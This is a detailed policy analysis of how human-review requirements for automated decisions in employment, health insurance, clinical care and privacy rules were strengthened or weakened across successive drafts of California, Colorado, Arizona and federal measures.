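Legislators added and removed the prediction ban twice over fourteen months. The July 2025 version covered any tool that predicts or infers a worker's behaviour, beliefs, intentions, personality or emotional state. Legislators cut the ban in September and revived it in SB 947, then limited it to predictions that an employer meant to use in an employment decision, and finally deleted it.

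Two narrower rules survive. An employer may not use software to infer a protected characteristic such as religion or disability. It also may not "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. Before 2 July, the second rule had "or" instead of "and", so the prediction alone was arguably illegal. The June committee analysis describes a real product that uses staff surveys and personnel data to flag groups or locations vulnerable to union organising. An employer that used it to predict who would join a union was at risk under the earlier wording, but now breaks the rule only if it also punishes a worker.

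The removal of the ban on predictions is relevant to why the human oversight mandate changed, even though the two were separate provisions. Legislators who had come to doubt human review would probably have kept or added other protections to make up for it, but SB 947 lost the other protections at the same time as the stricter review.

### Who the act no longer protects

Amendments on 21 August narrowed the bill's coverage from "workers", including independent contractors, to employees, and the enacted version kept that limit. The amendments also removed "deactivation", so a driver who works as a contractor and loses access to an app has no rights under the act.

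McNerney had cited three cases in support of the bill, according to an Assembly floor analysis on CalMatters. In one, an algorithm set unequal pay for nurses who found shifts through gig apps. In another, Uber Eats suspended a driver after biased facial recognition failed to identify him. In the third, software locked a California developer out of his office and computer because of a data error, and he lost three weeks' pay. If the nurses and the driver work as contractors, only the developer's case falls within the final act.

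Employees who do have rights depend on officials to enforce them, because an amendment on 16 June removed their right to sue. On 21 August, another amendment changed the Labor Commissioner's duty from "shall enforce" to "may enforce". Public prosecutors can also bring cases. The commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year under the earlier, wider text. It estimated that investigating 285 additional cases would cost about $5.1 million a year, or roughly $17,900 a case. Those 285 cases would be about 7 per cent of 4,000 complaints. Each proven violation would bring a $500 civil penalty, but courts can also award damages and attorney's fees, so a large case might still be worth bringing.

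The burden of proof added in August partly makes up for this, since an employee rarely knows how heavily a manager relied on a score. But the clause contains a drafting error. The employer's burden begins once someone has shown that software played a part in "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". The drafters removed "deactivation" almost everywhere else but left it in this phrase, which does not mention termination, although the end of the clause does when it sets out what the employer must prove. A court may treat the mismatch as an obvious slip, but a lawyer defending a dismissal could argue that the burden does not apply to terminations.

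### The arguments of unions and employers

The unions supporting SB 947 argued that employers had already handed decisions to software. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. Of those, 20 per cent, or 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. A commercial website's survey is weak evidence of how often software fires people, but the unions' argument does not depend on a precise figure. They also said that the bill left employers free to use the tools as long as a human stayed in control.

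The Chamber's coalition said that it, too, was worried about workers losing their jobs solely because of a machine's output, but it objected that SB 947 was "not tailored to those scenarios". It predicted heavy compliance costs, lawsuits against even the smallest employers, and less investment in tools that might reduce bias. These complaints had some merit against the first draft, whose "assist" trigger would have required an independent investigation if a manager glanced at one attendance score before issuing a warning. They apply much less to the final act, which requires review only when an employer relies primarily on the software and no longer lets workers sue under it. The "not tailored" objection still appeared unchanged in the August analyses.

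Cities, counties and school districts opposed the bill for a different reason. They argued that their union contracts already let employees appeal personnel decisions, so the bill would duplicate existing procedures without funding the extra work. The act partly addresses this complaint by letting a union contract waive the act's requirements if the contract includes its own protections. The exemption also helps unions, since an employer that wants the waiver has to offer them something in return.

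### AB 1018 and the right to appeal

Another California bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018, proposed a right of appeal that extended well beyond the workplace. It covered automated decisions about apartment leases, school admissions and jobs, among others, LAist reported. Two related bills she had carried, AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in 2024, did not become law. They would have let people request an alternative to a decision made by software alone, where technically feasible.

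AB 1018 went further than they did. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, with a service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action as sponsors. Two Senate committees also approved it. In September, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until the next year to allow further talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

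The bill came back on 21 August 2026, the same day that the Assembly rewrote SB 947. Its earlier version had included impact assessments, rights to correct data and appeal decisions, and possible civil liability, according to the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The council wrote that the new amendments "substantially narrow" the bill, which now focused on adverse outcomes. That limit alone would have weakened the right of appeal less than it weakened the bill's other duties, because a person who got the apartment or the job would have had little to appeal anyway.

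The narrowing does not seem to have got the bill passed. Senators amended it again on 28 August and on 30 August made it ready for a floor vote, the last action FastDemocracy (2026) records. The legislative session ended the next day. On 1 September, GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed the bill as waiting in the Senate. It therefore appears to have died without a Senate vote, although a record made one day after the deadline could have missed a late one.

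AB 1018's right of appeal won a majority in one chamber but then disappeared completely, which is a larger loss than any single amendment to SB 947. A study of only enacted laws would leave the bill out.

### Colorado: a narrower law with a fuller review

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but published his reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. A bill to revise it failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, legislators delayed the start date to 30 June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened then proposed a replacement, and Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date.

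Colorado changed its trigger from "substantial factor" in the 2024 act to "materially influences" in the 2026 act, so the output must now affect the outcome, not merely be capable of affecting it. If a lender's model produced a score that could have changed a result but did not, the first act would have covered the case and the second probably does not. This change is smaller than California's from "assist" to "primarily", because a score can affect an outcome without being the main reason for it. The statute's definition of "materially influence" governs unless the attorney general redefines the term by rule.

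Colorado's requirements for the review became much more detailed. The 2024 act let consumers appeal an adverse decision and required the appeal to allow for "human review", but it did not say what the reviewer had to do. A clerk who read the system's score and agreed with it might have met this requirement. The Colorado General Assembly rewrote the law to require a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. On these points, Colorado's mandate grew stronger in the same year that California's grew weaker. California's reviewer does not have to look beyond the data that produced the score.

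Colorado improved its definition of review but made the duty to provide it easier to avoid. Under the 2024 act, a business had to offer human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal would harm the consumer, for example through a dangerous delay. Few businesses could have refused on technical grounds, because a person can nearly always read an application file. The 2026 act requires review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets businesses cite cost. For instance, a landlord who rejects 2,000 applicants a year and would spend $40 on each review could argue that $80,000 is too much. The old wording did not allow that argument.

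Colorado's 2026 act exempts more decisions than its 2024 act did. It covers seven areas of life instead of eight, and it adds an exclusion for "low-stakes or routine decisions". Under both acts, only the attorney general can enforce the human oversight requirement. The 2024 act gave businesses a defence if they found and fixed a violation and also followed a recognised risk-management framework. The 2026 act generally gives them sixty days after a warning to fix a violation, and it does not require them to follow such a framework.

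The largest cuts were to duties other than human oversight. The 2024 act had required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The 2026 act dropped those duties and kept notices, explanations, the correction of data and human review. Legislators chose to keep human review and also defined it, which suggests that they had not lost faith in it.

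### Outside pressure on Colorado

Colorado rewrote its act under unusual federal pressure. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, and it criticised Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

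In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The suit mainly challenged the law's rules on discrimination and disclosure, rather than a consumer's right to have a human review a rejected loan application.

The executive order and the xAI lawsuit did not start the retreat. Polis stated his reservations nineteen months before the order, and legislators had already postponed the act once by the time of the order. The working group published its proposal before xAI sued. The order and the lawsuit may have made legislators quicker to agree, or readier to cut the rules on discrimination, but they do not explain the more detailed review.

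### The scorecard

The marks below compare SB 7's July draft with its final text, SB 947 as introduced with the enacted version, and Colorado's first act with its second.

| Part of the mandate | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) | Colorado (2024 to 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Narrowed: "primarily" to "solely" | Narrowed: "assist" to "primarily" | Narrowed slightly; the attorney general may redefine it |
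| Decisions covered | Kept | Narrowed: no deactivations or contractors | Narrowed: new exclusions |
| Who reviews | Removed: the independent appeal reviewer | Kept: any human | Strengthened: training required |
| What the reviewer does | Narrowed: no investigation | Narrowed: "investigate" to "corroborate" | Strengthened: must consider the primary evidence |
| Timing | Narrowed: no appeal afterwards | Kept: before the employer acts on the output | Kept: afterwards, on request |
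| Exceptions | Narrowed: new exemptions for union contracts and federal work | Strengthened: smaller federal exemption | Left vague: "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Narrowed: no suits by workers | Narrowed: no suits by workers. Strengthened: burden of proof | Narrowed: easier to escape a penalty by fixing the violation |
| Start date | Kept | Narrowed: six months later | Narrowed: eleven months later |

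AB 1018 has no enacted version to mark. The bill seems to have died, and if it did, every part of its appeal right belongs under "removed".

The enacted version of SB 947 is weaker than its first draft in most rows of the table, but it compares more evenly with SB 7, the bill that Newsom vetoed. It covers fewer people than SB 7 and lacks that bill's notices. However, it forbids employers to use output they cannot corroborate and makes them prove that they followed the rules, and SB 7 did neither. Unlike SB 7, it also became law, and it takes effect next July.

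### What the drafts leave unexplained

Some of these changes have an obvious source. Newsom objected to the notices in October, and they were missing in February. The customer-ratings ban is harder to explain. Newsom objected to it in the same message, yet McNerney put it back in the new bill and removed it only in June. McNerney may have hoped that the governor would change his mind, or he may have wanted something to trade, and the drafts would be the same in either case.

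The removal of contractors from the bill has at least three possible explanations. It may have been a concession to Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, which opposed the bill and depend on contractors more than almost any other companies. It may have been a way to save money, since the Labor Commissioner's office had warned that covering contractors would add to its workload. Or the unions may have accepted it to secure protection for employees, who make up most of their members. This would fit Olson's theory, since contractors are harder to organise. All three companies were still listed as opponents on 26 August, five days after the amendment, perhaps because they wanted further changes or because nobody had updated the list.

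Replacing "independent investigation" with "corroborate" changed the reviewer's job more than any other revision, yet it is the least explained in the record. No opponent asks for it in the arguments that the official analyses quote. The closest is the Chamber's complaint about lost concessions, which had included the lighter review in SB 7's final text. Correcting an overly demanding requirement could explain a smaller change, such as dropping the investigation for written warnings but keeping it for dismissals.

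McNerney also had little need to soften the bill to get it through the legislature. The Senate had passed the stronger version 29 to 9 in May, and the Assembly passed the weaker one 53 to 14, twelve votes more than it needed. But he could not count on Newsom's signature, which he had failed to get once before. A deal with the governor's office would explain both the timing and the content of the August amendments. However, bill versions do not record such talks, and the veto message gives no sign that Newsom objected to an investigation by a human.

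The labels in the official history don't show why a bill was changed. LegiScan lists the changes of 16 June, which removed the workers' right to sue, as "author's amendments", meaning that McNerney offered them himself. He may have thought the bill better without that right, or he may have been told that it would fail with it. A dated letter proposing the new wording would be better evidence of the reason than the drafts are.

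## Health care: where the clinician's role was kept, strengthened or dropped

Health care is a test of whether an existing profession can protect a human oversight mandate. In California, an insurer that refuses to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary must have a licensed clinician make that decision, under a rule older than the state's AI bills. A manager, by contrast, needs no professional licence to dismiss a worker. Legislators and regulators mostly strengthened the clinician's role in decisions about paying for care, but California's legislators weakened it in hospitals and clinics, where staff use software to help decide what care to give.

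### Two insurers' systems

The insurance bills concern utilisation review, in which an insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary. The insurer may check before the patient is treated, which is called prior authorisation, or when it receives the claim.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check whether the diagnosis on a bill was one it accepted for the procedure. When it was not, a company doctor could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests. Patients could still be billed when claims were refused, but Cigna said that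 PxDx denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment.

The other system, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a 2023 class action in Minnesota in which the estates of deceased patients accused UnitedHealth of using the tool to stop payments too early. The complaint alleged that patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent figure is not an error rate for the tool. But the two figures together suggest that a right to appeal protects few patients if hardly anyone uses it.

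UnitedHealth replied that its staff, not nH Predict, decide coverage under Medicare's criteria, and described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims proceed and dismissed most of the others, without deciding who was right about the tool.

At Cigna, a licensed doctor signed every refusal, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. The dispute over nH Predict is instead about whether staff made the decisions themselves or followed its predictions.

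### SB 1120: from supervising to deciding

Senator Josh Becker introduced California's SB 1120 in February 2024, and the California Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, sponsored it. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, an early version required physicians to "supervise" AI tools that insurers used to approve, modify or deny requests. In April, the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) called this "physician oversight". By July, the bill required a clinician to personally make any decision to deny, delay or modify a request.

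The final text, in the California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2024), goes further, providing that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

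The clinician's job thus changed from monitoring the software to deciding the case, which clearly strengthened the role. The final text does not require a clinician for approvals, which the early version had covered. Patients lose little, since an approval gives them what their own doctor requested.

The section that SB 1120 amended already provided that "no individual" other than a competent licensed clinician could deny a request for medical reasons. An insurer might have argued that this restricted only people and allowed software to deny care, and SB 1120 ruled out that reading. The same section requires insurers to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for each denial. Regulators could already fine insurers that broke its rules.

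Three insurers' associations opposed SB 1120 unless Becker removed the clause on clinicians. They told the committee that insurers did not use the tools in isolation and that existing law already required a competent reviewer. They objected mainly to a requirement that reviewers come from the same or a similar specialty as the treating provider. The enacted text has no such requirement, but it still requires a clinician to make the decision. Legislators also narrowed the bill's ban on discrimination. In July the bill listed forbidden grounds, including a patient's expected length and quality of life, but the final text bars only discrimination that violates state or federal law.

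Becker did not need to give up the clinician's role to win votes. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly's health committee had approved it 16 to 0.

SB 1120 would make a batch refusal like Cigna's hard to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. However, it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to record how long a review took. A regulator would need the insurer's internal logs to find out, just as ProPublica needed company documents.

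### Arizona and Florida

A keyword search for AI would miss the human review requirement in Arizona's HB 2175, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in May 2025. The introduced bill barred insurers from using AI to deny a claim or a prior authorisation on medical grounds. The final act drops the reference to AI and requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

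Arizona's duty now applies to more decisions, because it covers refusals recommended by a junior employee as well as those recommended by software, though a program that compared the two texts might report that the AI rule had been deleted. The duty also applies whether or not a code-matching system such as PxDx counts as AI. The word "solely" is a weakness, but it matters less here than it would in a clause that determines when the duty applies, because a medical director who relies heavily on a score must still review the case and reach her own judgement.

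The Arizona Medical Association supported HB 2175. A Florida bill from the same year, SB 794, had no equally obvious group to support it. It covered insurance claims in general and would have required a "qualified human professional" to decide on denials. That person needed authority to adjust or deny claims but did not have to be a clinician. The bill died in committee, which is consistent with organised doctors protecting these mandates, but most bills die, so one failure is weak evidence.

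### Medicare's rules for private plans

Before the states passed these laws, federal regulators already required clinicians to review denials. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the federal government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare, mostly those aged 65 and over. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened the rule on who must review a request before a plan denies it as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must be a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field, whereas the old rule required only sufficient medical expertise.

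In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying the rules to algorithms. Plans could use software to assist with coverage decisions, but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A plan could not stop paying for nursing care only because an algorithm predicted that the patient should have recovered by then. This is the conduct alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, although CMS did not name nH Predict.

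In a June 2024 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and a bipartisan group of members of Congress asked CMS to prohibit AI tools in coverage denials until it had completed a systematic review of them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In November 2024 CMS proposed a milder measure, labeled as AI guardrails, that would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. CMS left the proposal out of its final rule in April 2025, after a change of administration. In a brief explanation, it acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it would consider whether to make rules later.

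This did not remove a human oversight mandate, because the proposal concerned equal treatment and gave no new task to a human reviewer. The 2023 requirement for clinician review and the rule that plans must consider the individual patient both stayed in force. The scorecard therefore lists oversight in Medicare Advantage as "strengthened" in 2023 and "kept" in 2025.

CMS has since introduced AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorisation for few services. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), designed to run for six years, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending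 they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. The model formally keeps the clinician's role, but she works for a company that earns more when she refuses, and the 2023 rule on expertise does not address that incentive.

### AB 1979: from exercising judgement to being able to exercise it

California's 2026 bills shifted the focus from insurers to patient care. They cover clinical decision support systems, which analyse a patient's data to make predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote AB 1979, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. The bill's main requirement changed three times in under four months.

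| Text of | What AB 1979 required |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No use of AI for any activity that needs a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | No use of AI for tasks that replace that judgement |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based "solely" on the system's output; a clinician exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving decisions based on it |
| 2 July | "Reasonable steps" to ensure that a clinician "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement |

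According to the California Legislature's summary, the March text imposed a ban rather than a duty of oversight. Read literally, it would have stopped a radiologist from using software to help read a scan. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the narrower version of 9 April. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the ban with the "solely" rule. Both changes make sense as corrections, because the first draft would have outlawed useful tools that leave the decision to a clinician.

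It explains the July change less well. The text of 23 April had already allowed software to inform a decision if a clinician reviewed and approved the result. The hospitals still objected. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, an alert for the California Hospital Association, Farouk complained that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from other AI. The complaint had some merit, because the duty to review and approve applied to any clinical decision based on an output, however minor. An exemption for minor software alerts would have met that complaint, but legislators instead removed the duty from every decision.

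Two sets of notes for state licensing officials show how the duty on facilities changed. In May, facilities had to ensure that a clinician "exercises independent professional judgment", according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By August, the board described a duty to take reasonable steps so that the clinician "retains the ability to exercise" that judgment.

Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a patient home and the doctor clicks "agree" without reading the chart. The hospital would have broken the April version, because nobody exercised independent judgement. Under the July version, it could reply that the doctor was free to disagree. If the hospital had given her forty patients to discharge in an hour, a court might find that she had no real ability to disagree, but the patient would first have to argue about "reasonable steps".

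One part of the mandate grew to cover more cases. The April duty to review applied to decisions "based on" an output, while the later duty applies whenever an output has "informed" the patient's care. The act also bars AI from independently performing work that requires a licence, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. This keeps much of the old rule against decisions by software alone.

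The California Hospital Association dropped its opposition after Bonta amended the bill, and its *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral. The records show the sequence that the organised-interests explanation predicts, in which a group makes a request, the duty is weakened and the group ends its opposition. However, no published draft shows who proposed the July wording. Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

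### AB 2575: the right to disagree

AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, concerned nurses and doctors who reject software's advice. The nurses' union and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. According to the California Legislature, the March version barred employers from retaliating against workers "because of" an override or a request to override. It also barred employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgement.

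In April, legislators changed "because of" to "based solely on", a change the California Board of Behavioral Sciences noted in May. If a hospital disciplined a nurse who had overridden a warning and also filed her notes late, she could have argued under the March text that the override was a reason for the punishment. Under the April text, the hospital could reply that the late notes were also a reason. Employment bills used "solely" in their triggers to limit which decisions were subject to review, while here it limited the reviewer's protection.

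The same amendment helped workers in one respect, by protecting those who relied on an output as well as those who rejected it. A nurse could therefore object if her employer punished her only for following a bad recommendation.

The bill also required facilities to tell clinicians about each system they used. California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes a notice that would have included the worker's authority to override. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the duty was still in the bill on 18 June, but the final version omits it. Cost is a plausible reason, since the University of California had estimated that complying with the April version would cost about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing each system and extracting data from its vendor. But legislators did not keep even a shorter notice limited to the right to override, which would have cost far less.

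Ortega had trouble finding votes. On 28 August the Senate refused to pass the bill, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 21 needed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. Senators agreed to reconsider, amended the bill the same day and passed it three days later. The bargaining explanation is therefore stronger here than for SB 947, but it cannot explain "based solely on", which appeared in April, when the bill was passing its committees comfortably.

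Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner, who handles workers' complaints, would have to rule on clinical standards outside that office's expertise. The drafters had tried to prevent this. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the commissioner need not decide whether a worker met the standard of care.

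That sentence did not resolve the objection. To decide whether a hospital had dismissed a nurse solely for an override, the commissioner would have had to assess the hospital's claim that the nurse had also practised badly. The narrower wording, which favoured employers, made this problem worse. Asking a clinical licensing board for an opinion on such cases might have solved it.

The hospital association complained more broadly that the bill would have stopped a hospital from taking adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the final text, which preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care and to follow the employer's written policies, except policies that required her to defer to the software. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, but not merely because she had disagreed with the system and it turned out to be right.

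In his veto message, Newsom did not discuss the bill's other main provision, on liability. When software gives harmful advice, its developer or the hospital may argue that a nurse's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", an intervening event that ends their own responsibility. AB 2575 would have prohibited that defence but let them present other evidence about who was at fault. The provision addressed the blame-shifting that Green had criticised. Because of the veto, developers and hospitals can still raise the defence, and courts can accept or reject it.

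### Information about bias, and a veto on mental health

On the same day Newsom signed SB 503, which requires developers and health providers to make reasonable efforts to find clinical systems with a foreseeable risk of biased results and to reduce that risk. The law doesn't require human review of individual decisions, but it does require developers to describe how they tested a system, what data they trained it on and its known risks. Reed Smith notes that developers have generally been unwilling to share this information.

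This could help a reviewer judge when to distrust an output. However, the documents go to the hospital or clinic, so a hospital could comply with SB 503 without telling its nurses what it had learned. The notice in AB 2575 would have gone to the clinicians who use the system.

Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic reports that he considered the bill's restrictions too broad, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening decisions, and invited further work on professional judgement. This was an argument for correcting the bill's scope. A clinic that screens thousands of patients might reasonably want clinicians to focus on worrying or unclear scores, though someone still has to decide which scores those are.

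### Does a licensed profession protect the mandate?

The marks below compare the texts legislators passed with three earlier ones: the early version of SB 1120, the 23 April version of AB 1979 (its first with a duty of oversight) and the March version of AB 2575.

| Part of the mandate | SB 1120 (2024) | AB 1979 (2026) | AB 2575 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Kept: use of software in utilisation review | Strengthened: "based on" to "informed by" | Narrowed: "because of" to "based solely on" |
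| Decisions covered | Narrowed: no approvals. Strengthened: delays added | Kept | Narrowed: no requests to override. Strengthened: reliance added |
| Who reviews | Narrowed: no specialty requirement | Kept: a licensed professional | Kept: staff in direct patient care |
| What the reviewer does | Strengthened: decides instead of supervising | Narrowed: need not review or approve | Narrowed: no notice of the right to override |
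| Exceptions | Kept: no feasibility clause | Left vague: "reasonable steps" | Narrowed: most employer policies still apply |
| Sponsor | Doctors' association | Nurses' union | Nurses' union and labour federation |
| Main opponents | Insurers | Doctors, hospitals, insurers and technology firms, before the July amendments | Doctors, hospitals, insurers and technology firms |
| Outcome | Signed | Signed | Vetoed, so every part is removed |

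The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120 in 2024, but it opposed AB 1979 in April 2026 and joined the coalition against AB 2575. The hospital association also supported SB 1120 and fought AB 2575. SB 1120 put duties on insurers, whose refusals cost doctors and hospitals money, while the 2026 bills put duties on hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices. Doctors were therefore defending their authority against insurers in 2024 and resisting new obligations in their own workplaces in 2026.

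The nurses' union had strong allies in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that unions had tied their support for a Newsom presidential run to nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health care workers. Union backing was apparently not enough where doctors and hospitals were opposed, although Newsom's stated objection to AB 2575 concerned the Labor Commissioner, not the interests of doctors or hospitals.

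Cost may explain the outcomes as much as organisation does. By their own account, insurers already had professionals monitoring their tools, so SB 1120 required little change. If that was true, the mandate survived partly because it would cost them little. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that it was false, but insurers could hardly have told legislators so. AB 2575's opponents could cite a cost of $30 million a year at one university system, at least until legislators removed the notice requirement.

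Licensing affected who makes the decision more consistently than how they make it. SB 1120, HB 2175, the Medicare Advantage rule and AB 1979 all leave a licensed professional in charge, while SB 947 accepts any human. Yet SB 947 requires that human to "corroborate" the output, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, and AB 1979 does not require the clinician to check anything. Legislators could leave out a checking requirement because malpractice law and licensing boards already punish careless doctors and nurses. The risk of punishment gives clinicians a reason to override a bad recommendation, but it doesn't stop their employers from punishing them for doing so.

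## What agency rulemaking files show: California's privacy rules and New York City's hiring rules

Agency rulemaking files explain changes better than bill drafts do, because a California agency must reply to every written comment and give its reasons for each change. The California Privacy Protection Agency did this in 2024 and 2025 for its rules on automated decisions, which in their final form apply only to decisions made solely or almost solely by automated systems. The record of New York City's rules on hiring software contains less about motives, but researchers and auditors have checked what employers did after the rules took effect.

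In November 2020, California voters approved a law that created the privacy agency and required it to write rules on people's rights to learn about, and opt out of, a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. The law left the agency to define that term. The definition is important because a business whose software is not ADMT has no obligations to people under this part of the rules.

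California's rules encourage human review indirectly, without requiring a business to put a human in charge. A business that uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for an important decision does not have to offer an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person. If its staff properly review the software's output before deciding, the software does not count as ADMT.

### How the trigger narrowed

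The agency published several versions of the definition in under two years. Syrenis, a privacy software vendor, reproduces the December 2023 version, and AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* contains the March 2024 version. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the final wording.

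| Version | What the software must do to count as ADMT |
|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Make or execute a decision, or "facilitate" a human's decision |
| March 2024 draft; trigger kept in the November 2024 proposal | Execute a decision, replace a human's, or "substantially facilitate" it by supplying "a key factor" |
| May 2025 revision, adopted July 2025 | Replace a human's decision or "substantially replace" it, meaning that the business decides "without human involvement" |

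The first change, from "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", came before the formal comment period and looks like a correction, because almost any office program facilitates decisions. The March 2024 draft also exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spellcheckers, unless a business used them to make or substantially facilitate a decision. An employer that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which workers to dismiss would still have been using ADMT.

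The second change was much larger. The invented employer dismisses 1,000 workers a year, including 50 by software alone, 400 mainly on a score and 300 with the score as one input among several. The "key factor" wording would have covered the first 450 and probably some of the 300. The adopted wording covers the 50, plus any others in which the manager's review was too superficial to count. If every manager reviews properly, coverage falls from at least 450 dismissals to 50, or by 89 per cent.

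The agency also shortened the list of "significant decisions" the rules cover. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries and medicine, excluded advertising, and kept loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. The November proposal also covered extensive profiling, such as tracking employees or shoppers, even where no significant decision followed, but the final opt-out does not.

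### A test that is also an exit

Under the adopted rule, a person counts as involved in a decision only if she meets three conditions, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to the last round of comments, discusses at length. She must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
- "review and analyze the output" and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision";
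- have "authority" to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The California agency's test requires a more demanding review than SB 947, the employment act, which lets a reviewer check a score against the same data that produced it. A manager who clicks "confirm" on a list of dismissals does not meet the agency's test, so her employer is still using ADMT and must give the workers notice and the other rights.

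But an employer whose managers pass the test is exempt from the ADMT rules altogether. It doesn't have to tell workers about the software beforehand, let them opt out or explain the result. Even so, a careful review of every case may protect workers better than a right to opt out that few people use.

The employer decides, at least at first, whether its own managers meet the standard for human oversight. If it decides they do, the people affected, who are the most likely to complain, get no notice under these rules. Similarly, a tenant who never learns that software scored her application has no reason to ask how long anyone spent reading it.

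In 2025, several commenters objected that the definition let companies "self-certify" that the rules did not apply, and they warned of automation bias. Some asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency refused. It replied that a business using ADMT would break the law if it certified that the rules did not apply, and that the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

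The first reply is true but leaves out how anyone would discover the breach. The second is more useful. Although it isn't part of the rule, it shows businesses how the agency interprets "analyze", and the agency could cite it against a company whose reviewers spend two seconds on each file.

### The opt-out and its exceptions

A business that uses automated decisionmaking technology for a significant decision must describe it beforehand, explain the logic and the outcome to anyone who asks, and let people opt out. It must also say how it will make decisions about people who opt out.

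A business can avoid the opt-out by offering a human appeal. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency rewrote this exception so that businesses without adequate human review could not use it. The earlier text asked for a "qualified" reviewer. The new text specifies that the reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal, and have authority to change the decision.

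The appeal still gives people less than the opt-out in one respect, because it doesn't let them avoid the automated decision and comes only after they have been refused the loan or the flat. Few people may appeal, if the complaint against UnitedHealth is any guide.

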